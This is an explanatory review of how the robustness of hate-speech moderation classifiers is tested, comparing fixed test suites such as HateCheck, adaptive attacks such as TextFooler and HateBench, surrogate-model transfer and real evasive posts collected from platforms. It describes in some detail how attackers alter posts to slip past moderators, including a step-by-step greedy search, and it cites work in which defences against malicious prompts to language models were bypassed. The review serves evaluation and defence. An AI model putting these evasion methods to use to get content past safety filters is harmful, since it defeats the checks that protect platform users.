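| Letters missing | Hateful | 140 | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces between words missing | Hateful | 141 | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Spaces added between letters | Hateful | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
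| Digits for letters | Hateful | 173 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Hateful statement negated | Harmless | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the targeted group | Harmless | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective caught nearly all the plainly worded dislike but missed almost a third of the cases with digits. It did worst on harmless cases, flagging 128 of the 133 sentences that reject hate by negating it, such as statements that no member of a group deserves to die. Reporting only its overall accuracy of 76.6%, the highest of the four systems, would have hidden these failures.

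Because 68.8% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, a moderator that flagged everything would be 68.8% accurate, more accurate than either BERT classifier. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones, avoids this problem because flagging everything scores only 0.5. By this measure, the four moderators ranged from 0.48 (SiftNinja) to 0.69 (Perspective).

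SiftNinja's results show why a score on altered posts needs a baseline. It caught 22.5% of the hateful cases with added spaces but only 7.9% of the plainly worded ones. Because it missed most hate however it was spelled, researchers can learn very little from the test about its resistance to evasion. HateCheck records which original each respelled case belongs to, so researchers can compare the two directly, as they would in a perturbation suite.

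HateCheck also has no harmless cases with the kinds of misspelling it tests. All 760 cases in its five spelling functions are hateful, so a moderator that flagged every misspelled post would get a perfect score on them, even though it would also remove harmless posts. The false alarms that Wang and colleagues found on altered harmless posts suggest that current models do make this kind of mistake. Researchers could test for it by adding misspelled versions of HateCheck's harmless cases.

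### HateCheck's descendants

Multilingual HateCheck, published in 2022, extended the tests to other widely spoken languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with 13,579 checked cases, and also reports results for four languages of Singapore from an earlier project. Local experts chose the groups and slurs, and native speakers reviewed machine translations of the templates. Among the models that the team had not trained further on hate speech, OpenAI's o3 had the best F1 in all eight languages, between 80% in Thai and 89% in Indonesian. Counter-speech was the hardest function. These scores are lower than recent English ones, although o3 is an older model.

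HateCheck's sentences are short and simple, averaging about nine words, and it repeats the same sentences for every group. Real hate, however, varies with its target. People who attack immigrants often accuse them of crime, for instance, while attacks on transgender people are more likely to concern sexuality. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) therefore used GPT-3.5 to write new cases for each group and function. A second model checked whether each case had the intended meaning, and 4,731 of the 5,874 candidates passed. The new cases exposed weaknesses in a strong classifier that the original HateCheck had not.

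Neither project does much to measure evasion. Jin and colleagues dropped all five spelling functions because misspelling is not specific to hate speech. Ng and colleagues omitted most spelling variations to make translation easier, and kept tests of disguised text mainly for Mandarin and Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. Both decisions make sense for testing whether a model recognizes hateful meaning, but a high score on either suite reveals little about how a moderation system handles altered posts. Even in the original HateCheck, only a fifth of the cases involve altered spelling.

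### Rising scores and leaked cases

HateCheck's cases have not changed since it was published, so researchers can use it to compare moderators from different years. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran it on four language models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.953 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash to 0.966 for DeepSeek Flash, well above Perspective's 0.69 in 2020.

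Progress was uneven. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for three earlier language models. Llama 3 misjudged 7.8% of the hateful cases with added spaces, while Mistral misjudged 33%, worse than Perspective's 26% in 2020. But Llama 3 also wrongly flagged 94% of the counter-speech that quotes hate, so its low error rate on added spaces may partly reflect a tendency to flag too much.

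With scores this high, HateCheck can hardly rank the best models any more, because the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst of the four models in 2026 overlap slightly. Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about what counts as hate. All four models misjudged the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected. HateCheck labels such cases harmless because they fall outside its definition of hate speech, but a platform that bans all abuse would want its moderator to flag them.

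Other errors are more serious. In 2020, the BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets missed hate against women about twice as often as hate against other groups. Wang and Song found the same kind of gap in two of the 2026 models, using 421 templates in which only the name of the group changes. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models often described the statements they missed as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly protects people on the basis of sex did not reliably close the gap.

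Nine of Hy4's 32 misses on statements about women involved altered spelling, but the spelling did not cause many of these misses. Hy4 tended to miss a respelled statement when it had also missed the plain version. The correlation between errors on such linked cases was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors always occur together.

A model may also score well on a public test because it saw the answers in training. HateCheck's cases have been freely available online for years, and developers often train language models on text collected from the web. Röttger and colleagues also suggested that developers could improve a weak model by training it on new cases similar to those it had failed. That is reasonable advice, but afterwards the same test is a less reliable measure of how the model handles unfamiliar posts. None of this proves that the four models owe their scores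 to leaked cases, and the scores alone can't show whether they do.

Training a model on a few examples from a test suite can raise its recall without teaching it to read disguised words. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples from their own suite. For three kinds of alteration, its recall rose from between 51% and 73% to at least 95%, but the share of harmless posts that it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. When native speakers read the model's explanations, they found that it had misunderstood between 43% and 74% of the altered posts, depending on the alteration. A suite with only toxic posts would not have revealed the extra false positives, so the training would have seemed almost completely successful.

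Test designers can guard against leaks by keeping some cases secret or by regularly writing new ones. Language models have made new cases easy to produce, as GPT-HateCheck shows. But both methods give up some of the advantages of fixed tests, because outsiders can't check the labels of secret cases, and scores from different years are hard to compare when the cases change. A sensible compromise is to run the old public cases alongside new ones written to the same specification. If a model does much better on the old set, leakage is a likely explanation.

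### What a pass and a failure show

Röttger and colleagues write that passing a functional test shows that a model lacks one particular weakness but does not establish a general strength. They recommend using HateCheck to supplement tests on real posts, not replace them. Moderators score much higher on HateCheck than on random tweets, which supports this advice, although the rarity of hate explains much of the difference.

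The limitation is especially serious for evasion. A moderator that recognises "pinaepple" may still miss a spelling that is not in the test, or a combination of two alterations that it can handle separately. The possible alterations are endless, and evaders have no reason to limit themselves to those that researchers have published. Fixed cases also do not change in response to the moderator, whereas the attack in *EvoHarmBench* (2026) keeps rewriting each post to get it past the moderator under test.

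Supporters of fixed tests reasonably reply that a failure still counts. HateCheck's cases are short, and nearly all its annotators agreed on the labels. If a moderation system catches a plain sentence but misses the same sentence with a few spaces added, it has a weakness, whatever else it can do. Testers can find that weakness without a skilled attacker or access to the platform's data. The sentence's artificial simplicity doesn't matter, because an evader can write simple sentences too.

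Failure rates on a fixed test should also give a minimum for how vulnerable the same moderator is on the same kind of post, though the true risk may be much higher. In the test by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini missed 51% of the toxic posts that contained sound-alikes. An evader who knew nothing about the moderator and always used sound-alikes would get about half of such posts through. One who could also retry the caught posts with the other seven alterations would do at least as well, and probably better.

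A failure is this informative only if the moderator caught the unaltered post, since otherwise the alteration can't have caused the failure. Readers must also still understand the altered post, and the test's definition of hate must match the platform's rule, which it did not for most of the errors that all four models shared in 2026. The result applies only to one version of the moderator at one threshold. Röttger and colleagues counted a post as flagged if Perspective scored it above 50%, so a platform with a lower threshold would have caught more of the altered posts and flagged more harmless ones.

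Even when a model clearly fails on an alteration, the test doesn't measure how often people use it. HateCheck has 173 cases with digits and 133 with swapped letters, but these numbers don't reflect how common either is on any platform. Developers need that information from another source to decide which weakness to fix first.

Fixed tests are most useful when developers run them before and after every change. Ng and colleagues trained Google's open model Gemma on labelled social media posts and tested it on the same cases before and after. Its F1 rose from 74% to 86% in Singlish but fell from 77% to 65% in Mandarin. A developer who checked only the Singlish result would have released a model that was worse at moderating Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suspect that the training posts contained too few of the disguised spellings that appear in the Mandarin test.

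## The case for attacks tuned against the model under test

A fixed test gives every moderation system the same cases, but someone whose post is removed for breaking the rules can change it and try again. Supporters of adaptive attacks want tests to include these retries. They follow computer security, where engineers call a system robust only if it withstands the best possible attack within stated limits.

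In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set a standard for testing defences in machine learning, mainly for image classifiers. A defence is a change to a model meant to make it harder to fool. Researchers had published many defences, and others had quickly broken most of them. Carlini's team therefore asked developers to write down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then to try as hard as possible to defeat their own defence within it. They considered tests with attacks not adapted to the defence "of very limited utility".

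One argument for tuning attacks against the model under test is that random tests seldom find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An attacker needs only one failure and may find it quickly by searching for it.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed all 13 of the defences they selected. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked on all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each one must be tuned to a particular defence. Developers of defences for language models later repeated the mistake. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues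 (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### The attacker's search problem

Write *s*(*x*) for the hate score that a moderator gives to a text *x*, and *t* for the threshold above which the platform acts. Let *M*(*x*) be the set of all texts that mean the same to readers as *x*. The attacker wants the text in that set with the lowest score, which is

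*m*(*x*) = min { *s*(*x*′) : *x*′ in *M*(*x*) }.

If *m*(*x*) is above *t*, no rewording gets the post through. The moderator's recall against the best possible attack is therefore the share of hateful posts for which *m*(*x*) is above *t*.

A fixed test replaces *M*(*x*) with a short list. Suppose the list has three altered versions of a post, with scores of 0.81, 0.76 and 0.74, and the threshold is 0.7. The moderator catches all three and passes the test, even if a fourth version would have scored 0.4. The lowest score on the list can't be below the lowest score in the whole set, so a fixed test gives only an upper limit on robustness. Any real attack also gives only an upper limit, because nobody can try every text in *M*(*x*). But a search guided by the moderator's outputs should get closer to the minimum.

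Testers should also record, for each post, whether any of the attacks worked, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack gets 40 of 100 posts past a moderator and another gets 40 different posts past it. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an evader who tries both on every post gets 80 through.

*M*(*x*) is the difficult part of the formula. With images, researchers can limit how much each pixel may change and assume that the picture still shows the same thing. No such measure exists for the meaning of a sentence, so researchers use approximations such as the number of words changed or a similarity score from another model. As a result, some of the texts counted as successful attacks no longer mean what the original did.

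Studies also report attack success in different ways. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as changing the moderator's decision on a text it first judged correctly. Some researchers report the attack success rate on those texts. Others report accuracy after the attack, which also counts the texts the moderator got wrong from the start. Chai and colleagues cite a character-level attack by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma that cut one hate speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%, so it changed about 86% of the decisions that had been right.

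### What the attacker can see

How close a search gets to the minimum depends on what the attacker learns from the moderator. Someone with a complete copy of the model can calculate gradients, which show how the score would change with a small change in each part of the input. One calculation gives a rough ranking of every word in the post by its effect on the score. The developers have this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model.

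Customers of a moderation service usually see only scores. They can still find out which words affect the score, but only by submitting a new version of the text for each word they want to test. Other attackers see only decisions, such as "flagged" or "not flagged". They learn nothing from a change that lowers the score without changing the decision, so they generally need many more attempts.

An attacker can also search for evasive text using a surrogate model, a stand-in that they control, and submit only the finished text to the real moderator. This works when the text transfers, meaning that it fools the moderator as well as the surrogate. Carlini and colleagues note that transfer often happens even between models with different designs and training data.

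They recommend that developers test against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system, because a system that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones, but the reverse isn't true. The advice rests on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a secret, such as a key, but only one that is easy to replace and that attackers can't work out by querying the system. A hidden list of forbidden words wouldn't qualify, because users could discover it by trial and error.

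An ordinary person posting on Facebook can't see the moderation model's gradients and probably can't submit hundreds of test posts. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test of whether real attackers can fool a particular spam filter should differ from a test of its worst case. Both are legitimate, as long as the tester says which one they ran.

### A greedy search on one sentence

Many text attacks use a greedy search, which makes the most promising change at each step and never goes back. Suppose a writer on the pineapple platform from earlier can see the moderator's scores. The moderator gives "Pineapple makes every pizza better" a score of 0.85, and the writer needs less than 0.7 to avoid demotion. All the numbers in this example are invented.

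The writer begins by removing one word at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Word removed | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| makes | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| every | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| pizza | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| better | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Removing "Pineapple" would bring the score below the threshold, but the sentence would no longer praise the banned topping, so the writer tries three ways of changing the word instead. "Pinaepple" lowers the sentence's score to 0.79, "Ananas" (another name for the fruit) to 0.76 and "Pine apple" to 0.74. The writer keeps "Pine apple", which scores lowest, and moves on to the next most influential word, "better". Misspelling it as "bettr" gives 0.72, and replacing it with "nicer" gives 0.66. That is below the threshold, so the search stops at "Pine apple makes every pizza nicer." The search took 11 queries: one for the original, five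 for the removals and five for the changes.

The result isn't necessarily the best available. The writer dropped "Ananas" early and never tried it with "nicer", though that pair might have scored 0.5. A greedy search can miss such combinations and so make a moderator look more robust than it is.

The same search would have gone badly if the writer had seen only decisions. Removing "Pineapple", "pizza" or "better" takes the score below 0.7, so the writer would have learned that these three words matter but not which matters most. The three changes to "Pineapple" would all have returned "still demoted", so the writer couldn't have told whether one was better than another. With a good surrogate, the writer could have run all 11 queries locally and submitted only one post.

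### Changing letters or changing words

Published attacks differ mainly in the changes they try once they have found the influential words. DeepWordBug swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters. PWWS and TextFooler substitute whole words. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, while TextFooler looks for words of similar meaning that also fit the sentence. TextBugger uses both typos and synonyms, as the pineapple writer did.

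A misspelling usually leaves the original word recognisable, but a spell-checker may be able to correct it before the moderator sees the post. Word substitution avoids this by using only correctly spelled words, but a substitute rarely means exactly the same as the original. The nearest ordinary synonym for an offensive word is often more polite, and an attack that replaces an insult with a mild word gets the post through by removing the offence.

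Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tried to get around this by learning substitutes from social media. They started with 13 million deleted tweets and removed every tweet that any of four classifiers labelled offensive. They expected many of the remaining 8.5 million to contain offensive language that people had noticed but software had missed, though they acknowledge that some may have been deleted for other reasons. They used these tweets to adjust a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. For each influential word, the attack tried the 20 nearest words as substitutes.

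Their attacker searches for evasive text using only a surrogate model and never queries the target. The target moderators were two BERT classifiers, a combination of three other neural networks, a list of offensive words, and Perspective. On a public set of test tweets, they caught between 54% and 69% of the offensive tweets before any alteration. The greedy search with the adjusted embedding lowered these figures by 13 to 46 percentage points, depending on the surrogate and the target. The largest fall, from 69% to 23%, came when one BERT classifier was the surrogate for the other. When the surrogate and the target were the same model, the moderator caught almost nothing.

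Rusert and colleagues also repeated four of the simple alterations that Gröndahl's team had published in 2018, such as removing spaces and adding the word "love". One of the BERT classifiers, whose developers had added a step that restores word boundaries, caught no fewer offensive tweets after any of the four. A tester who relied on those alterations would have found no weakness in it, but the greedy search lowered its recall by 18 to 39 points.

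The deleted tweets seem to have helped less than the team's reasoning suggests. Averaged over all pairs of surrogate and target, recall fell by 26 points with the adjusted embedding and by 28 points with an ordinary one trained on general tweets. The adjusted embedding did better against the BERT classifier that resisted most, but worse against the word list, Perspective and the combined networks. Its substitutes may still read more naturally. Crowd workers found 70% of a sample of 50 altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals, but the team did not run the same check on the ordinary embedding.

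### HateBench

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known adaptive attacks on commercial moderators. They were interested in automated hate campaigns, in which a language model writes posts and an attack algorithm alters them until they pass moderation. Six language models produced 7,838 texts about 34 groups, and three of the researchers labelled them. The team first tested eight moderators on the unaltered texts, and F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.86.

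They then attacked three of the eight: Perspective, OpenAI's text-only moderator at the time, and TweetHate, an open classifier that had scored highest. The attacker could see the models' scores but nothing inside them. The team chose 120 hateful texts that all three had caught and applied five attacks to each. Four were the algorithms described above, and the fifth used a small language model to paraphrase the whole text. The table shows the average number of queries per text and the attack success rate, which counts every evasion whether or not the text stayed readable or hateful.

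| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 78.2% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 82–126 |
| TextBugger (letters and words) | 84.9% | 83.3% | 78.3% | 131–194 |
| PWWS (words) | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 456–504 |
| TextFooler (words) | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 207–329 |
| Paraphrase (whole text) | 82.4% | 93.9% | 83.3% | 11–19 |

Word substitution worked best on all three moderators. Paraphrasing took fewer than 20 queries, but when the researchers read a sample of the results, they judged fewer than half of the paraphrases to be as hateful as the originals. The other attacks kept the hate in at least 71% of the sampled texts. When they lost it, it was mostly because they had replaced the name of the targeted group, which was often the word with the most influence on the score. When the researchers barred TextFooler from replacing those names, it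 still succeeded between 85% and 96% of the time, and at least 95% of the sampled texts remained as hateful as before.

Most of these attacks need a hundred or more near-identical queries per post, which a real platform could notice or limit. Shen and colleagues therefore also gave the attacker a surrogate, a copy of each moderator trained to imitate its decisions on thousands of texts they had submitted to it. The copies agreed with the originals on 93% to 96% of new texts from the same collection. The team then ran TextFooler against the copy and submitted each finished text to the real moderator once. Between 21% and 50% got through. Using the copy's gradients barely helped, with between 21% and 51% getting through.

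The paper describes this approach as 13 to 21 times faster than attacking the moderator directly, but that figure excludes the work of building the copy. The real moderator had to label about 5,800 texts to train it. A direct attack on Perspective took 329 queries per text, so the copy saves queries only for an attacker who wants to alter about 18 texts or more, and it gets roughly half as many texts through as the direct attack. Copies trained on fewer texts may be more efficient, since a TweetHate copy trained on only 100 labelled texts still got 23% of posts past the original.

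Real attackers might find transfer harder. The team drew both the copies' training texts and the 120 attacked texts from the same collection, so most of the 120 were probably in the training set. An attacker whose training texts differed more from the final posts would have a copy that was less accurate on those posts.

### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute repeated these experiments in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026). They first ran the same attacks on the same 120 texts. For Perspective and TweetHate, most success rates were within a percentage point of the published ones, and the attacks ranked in almost the same order. The team also attacked 120 newly generated texts, some of them from a language model that Shen's team had not used. TextFooler succeeded on at least 91% of these new texts against every moderator.

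The replication also found a flaw in how the original team selected its texts. HateBench's paper does not state the thresholds, so Becker's team recovered them from the published code and data. For OpenAI's moderator, Shen's team counted a text as caught if it scored above 0.055 when choosing the 120 texts, but as evasive if it scored below 0.37 during the attack. Six of the 120 texts scored below 0.37 before anyone altered them. These six don't seem to have counted as successes, because the published rates fit a total of 114 texts (DeepWordBug's 72.8%, for example, is 83 out of 114). But the low selection threshold also let in texts that scored only just above 0.37, which would have been easy to push below it.

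Becker and colleagues then drew another 120 texts from the original collection, this time using the same thresholds throughout. Success rates against Perspective and TweetHate averaged 6.2 percentage points lower than on the first set, and the team concludes that the original results were slightly too high. That is plausible, but the mismatched threshold can't be the direct cause, since it applied only to OpenAI's moderator. Texts that are borderline for one moderator may also tend to be borderline for the others. The drop could also be chance. With 120 texts, a success rate of 85% has a margin of error of about six points, and every attack used the same two sets, so an unusually easy first set would have raised all the original rates together.

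By the time of the replication, OpenAI had replaced the moderator that Shen's team attacked. On the original texts, Becker and colleagues found that success rates against the new moderator differed from the earlier ones by about five points on average, mostly downward, and they describe it as slightly more robust. Nearly half of that average comes from the version of TextFooler that doesn't change group names, whose success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%. The 95.5% figure can't be a share of 114 texts, so it probably comes from a smaller sample. For the other five attacks, success rates fell by only 2.5 points on average, and ordinary TextFooler's rose from 97.4% to 99.1%. The new moderator may be somewhat more robust, but even the weakest attack, DeepWordBug, got 71% of the texts past it.

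Moderators built on large language models can also be evaded. Yang and colleagues attacked 13 widely used moderators, including several of this kind, in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026). Their attacker had an ordinary user account, saw only the moderator's decisions and sometimes its scores, and got three attempts. The moderators detected fewer than 1% of the resulting texts, while people recognised the harmful message in more than 86%.

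### When an attack fails

The main objection to adaptive attacks is that their failures are hard to interpret. If an attack gets only 10% of posts past a moderator, the moderator may be robust, or the attacker may have been unskilled, impatient or using the wrong method. Chai and colleagues list two studies in which language models rephrased harmful texts. The success rate was 15.7% against a misinformation classifier in one and 90.7% against a hate speech classifier in the other. We can't tell from these numbers whether the first classifier was tougher or the first attack weaker. Most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had passed their developers' own adaptive tests, which turned out to be too weak.

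Adaptive attacks also make it harder to compare moderators. If experts tune a separate attack for each moderator, differences in the results may reflect the experts' skill. Running one standard algorithm on all the moderators makes the comparison fairer, but the attack is then no longer adapted to any particular one.

HateBench takes the second course. Its four word and letter attacks respond to the moderator's scores, but they date from 2018 to 2020, and nobody redesigned them for Perspective or OpenAI. That makes it a fairly weak adaptive test by Carlini and Tramèr's standard. The high success rates still stand, because a stronger attacker would do at least as well, but the evidence that OpenAI's new moderator is more robust is weaker. Training a model on text altered in these ways could produce the same small drop in the attacks' success, so the drop is little evidence of how the new model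 would withstand an attack designed for it.

The usual reply to the objection is that testers must report the attack's strength along with the score. At a minimum, readers need to know what the attacker could see, what changes it was allowed to make, and how many attempts it could make (the query budget). A curve of success against query budget is more useful than a single number because it shows whether success was still rising when the attacker stopped.

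Carlini and colleagues also suggest checks that can expose a badly run attack. Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, until it reaches 100% when the attacker may change anything. Doubling the length of the search should make no difference; if it does, the tester stopped too soon. An attacker with more access should do better than one with less. HateBench's results pass part of this last check, since direct attacks did far better than transferred ones. But on one copy of Perspective, TextFooler succeeded 99.2% of the time without gradients and 97.5% with them, so the gradient version evidently did not make full use of its extra access.

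The number of queries alone can understate the effort behind an attack. Yang and colleagues needed only three per post, but they had already run a two-round study with human participants to find out which alterations people could still read. However, an attacker needs to run such a study only once and can then reuse the results against any number of moderators.

With this information, other researchers can at least check a result. Shen's team reported that TextFooler got 96.6% of the texts past Perspective, with access to scores and an average of 329 queries per text. Becker's team recovered the missing threshold, 0.356, then ran the same attack on the same texts and also got 96.6%.

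## The case for collecting evasive posts from real platforms

A successful attack on a moderator shows that some wording can evade it, but not that any evader would think of that wording. Perturbation suites have a similar weakness, because researchers choose the alterations. Supporters of field samples argue that a test should contain what people actually write. Otherwise, developers may work on alterations nobody uses and overlook common ones.

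Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded public chat in four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, and recovered about two million messages. After Roblox filtered their messages, some players split a message over several lines so that no single line gave it away. HateCheck and the Chinese suites present one text at a time, so a moderation system could pass them all and still miss this kind of evasion.

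### How ANTHRO collects spellings

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, built test cases from spellings people had really used. They began with 18.3 million texts, including comments from Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. They chose these texts because abusive text was likely to contain altered words. Their algorithm, ANTHRO, sorted every distinct word in the texts by sound.

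The sorting adapts Soundex, an old code for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, one for each group of similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. But "better", "bitter" and "butter" also share a code, so ANTHRO keeps the first two letters, which separates them. It also treats look-alike characters such as "o" and "0" as the same.

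Within each sound group, ANTHRO compares words by edit distance, the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. In the main experiments, a spelling counted as a variant of a word if the two shared a code and had an edit distance of at most one. On the pineapple platform, ANTHRO would accept "pineaple". It would reject "pinaepple", because swapping two letters counts as two replacements, and it would never find "pine apple", because it processes one word at a time. Despite these limits, it extracted more than 600,000 variants.

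ANTHRO makes a test case by running the same kind of greedy search as TextBugger, but it tries only the collected spellings. The spellings are real, but ANTHRO puts them into sentences whose writers never used them.

### Human and machine spellings compared

Le and colleagues studied attacks that alter the spelling of offensive words, such as VIPER, which replaces letters with accented ones. They checked how many of each attack's spellings people really use. They counted a spelling as used on Reddit if at least 50 different people had written it, and on news sites if it appeared anywhere in 34 million comments.

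| Attack | Used on Reddit | Used in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

ANTHRO had an advantage here because its own source texts included Reddit and news comments. TextBugger also did better than its 7.1% suggests. It produced 11,000 spellings that people use, not far short of ANTHRO's 16,000, along with 141,000 that did not appear in the comments. The table is better evidence that invented alterations include many that nobody uses than that they omit the real ones.

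Unrealistic spellings can also be easy to clean up. The version of DeepWordBug that the team ran relied on look-alike characters. It fooled two classifiers on 38% to 68% of the texts they had caught, depending on the classifier and dataset, but on only 1% to 6% after a filter turned those characters back into ordinary letters. When that filter was combined with an accent remover and a spelling corrector, ANTHRO still succeeded 73.7% of the time on average and TextBugger 66.3%. All these rates count an attack as successful even if it made the text unreadable.

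The team tested meaning separately by showing people an original comment alongside ANTHRO's and TextBugger's altered versions. Participants chose which version better kept the meaning and which looked more like a person's writing. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means everyone chose ANTHRO, crowd workers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human-likeness, while professional annotators averaged 0.75 and 0.70. Each average came from only about 50 observations. Participants also only compared the two versions, so both could have been hard to read.

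The results on Perspective are now mainly of historical interest, because Jigsaw kept retraining the model. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and replaced words at random with spellings people had used. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they replaced a quarter of the words and to 0.82 when they replaced half. They call this score precision, but all 200 comments were toxic, so it is presumably recall. In a separate test, a search that could choose between ANTHRO's spellings and TextBugger's invented ones lowered the score to 0.12. Most of that drop may come from the search or the invented spellings, so it is poor evidence about what people write.

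### CrypText

The same group turned the method into a searchable database, described in *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023). It held more than two million distinct words, including correct spellings, in over 400,000 sound groups. A crawler regularly added new words from Twitter's public stream. Users with access could look up variants of a word, restore altered words in a text, or track a variant's use on Reddit.

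The team also used the database to find whole posts, by searching a platform for every known spelling of a word. Of the tweets they found in November 2021 by searching for "vaccine", 46% were negative in tone. The share rose to 61% when they added the altered spellings to the search.

CrypText records those spellings but not why people used them, and some people may not have been trying to evade a moderator. Le and colleagues found that posters often alter a word for emphasis, for instance by capitalising part of a political party's name to reveal an insult inside it.

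### Four ways to find evasive posts

Keyword searches take little effort, and researchers can extend them as they go. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, looked for Chinese Google Maps reviews with a hidden meaning, often a complaint about a restaurant. They started with 23 known examples and read 5,391 restaurant reviews, of which only 19 contained coded language. They then searched about 118,000 reviews for the codes they had found, added any new codes in the results to their list, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. Their dataset, CodedLang, has 900 coded reviews among 7,744 labelled ones. They also used an outside dictionary of sound-alikes, but they would probably have missed any code that was in neither list and never appeared near a known one.

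Removed posts are already labelled, because someone has judged them. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, a 2026 paper, uses comments that the programming site Stack Overflow deleted after flagging and review, including 28,030 that were unfriendly but not openly rude. User reports identify posts that the moderator missed. *EvoHarmBench* starts from posts that passed moderation before users reported them.

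The most expensive method is to have experts read posts and label any evasion they find. Kaushik and Hasan's team narrowed the work by choosing 94 Roblox users who had already had messages filtered. They read 12,612 messages to see how these users reacted.

### Five hundred comments from RedNote

Guo and colleagues collected 500 public RedNote comments for their Chinese field sample, each with a sound-alike replacing part of a word. The replacement is another Chinese character in 352 comments, Latin letters in 87, digits in 32 and a mix of these in 29. Three native speakers labelled every comment, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.815 on whether it was offensive. Half the comments are harmless, and their odd spellings mostly come from wordplay or typing errors, so a moderator that flagged every comment with an odd spelling would be wrong about half of them.

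The team tested language models from 2024 and early 2025. In the last row of the table, the prompt also gave the comment's pronunciation in Latin letters.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.795 | 0.588 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.436 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o with pronunciation | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.651 |

Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its recall to 0.372. In one case, it generated a long explanation that treated a disguised insult as an ordinary remark about a building.

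The scores don't clearly support the argument by Guo and colleagues that invented sound-alikes are simpler than real ones. o3-mini caught 54% of the offensive RedNote comments, slightly more than the 49% of machine-made sound-alikes it caught in the suite by Yang and colleagues. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over both classes, was slightly lower on RedNote (0.68) than on ToxiCloakCN (0.73). Neither comparison is conclusive, because the prompts and the underlying posts differed.

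The RedNote sample also lacks the undisguised version of each comment, so it has no baseline. Researchers could create one by decoding the comments and resubmitting them. Wan and colleagues did this for a different task, in which models guessed a review's star rating. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 0.68 on coded reviews and 0.55 after decoding, close to its 0.52 on ordinary reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not improve with decoding, which suggests that coded reviews may also be hard for other reasons.

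### What each method leaves out

Suppose evaders publish 1,000 posts on a platform in one week, using three forms of evasion. The numbers are invented.

| Form | All posts | Removed by the moderator | Passed, then reported | Passed, never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 600 | 420 | 45 | 135 |
| Sound-alikes | 300 | 90 | 42 | 168 |
| Code words | 100 | 5 | 3 | 92 |
| Total | 1,000 | 515 | 90 | 395 |

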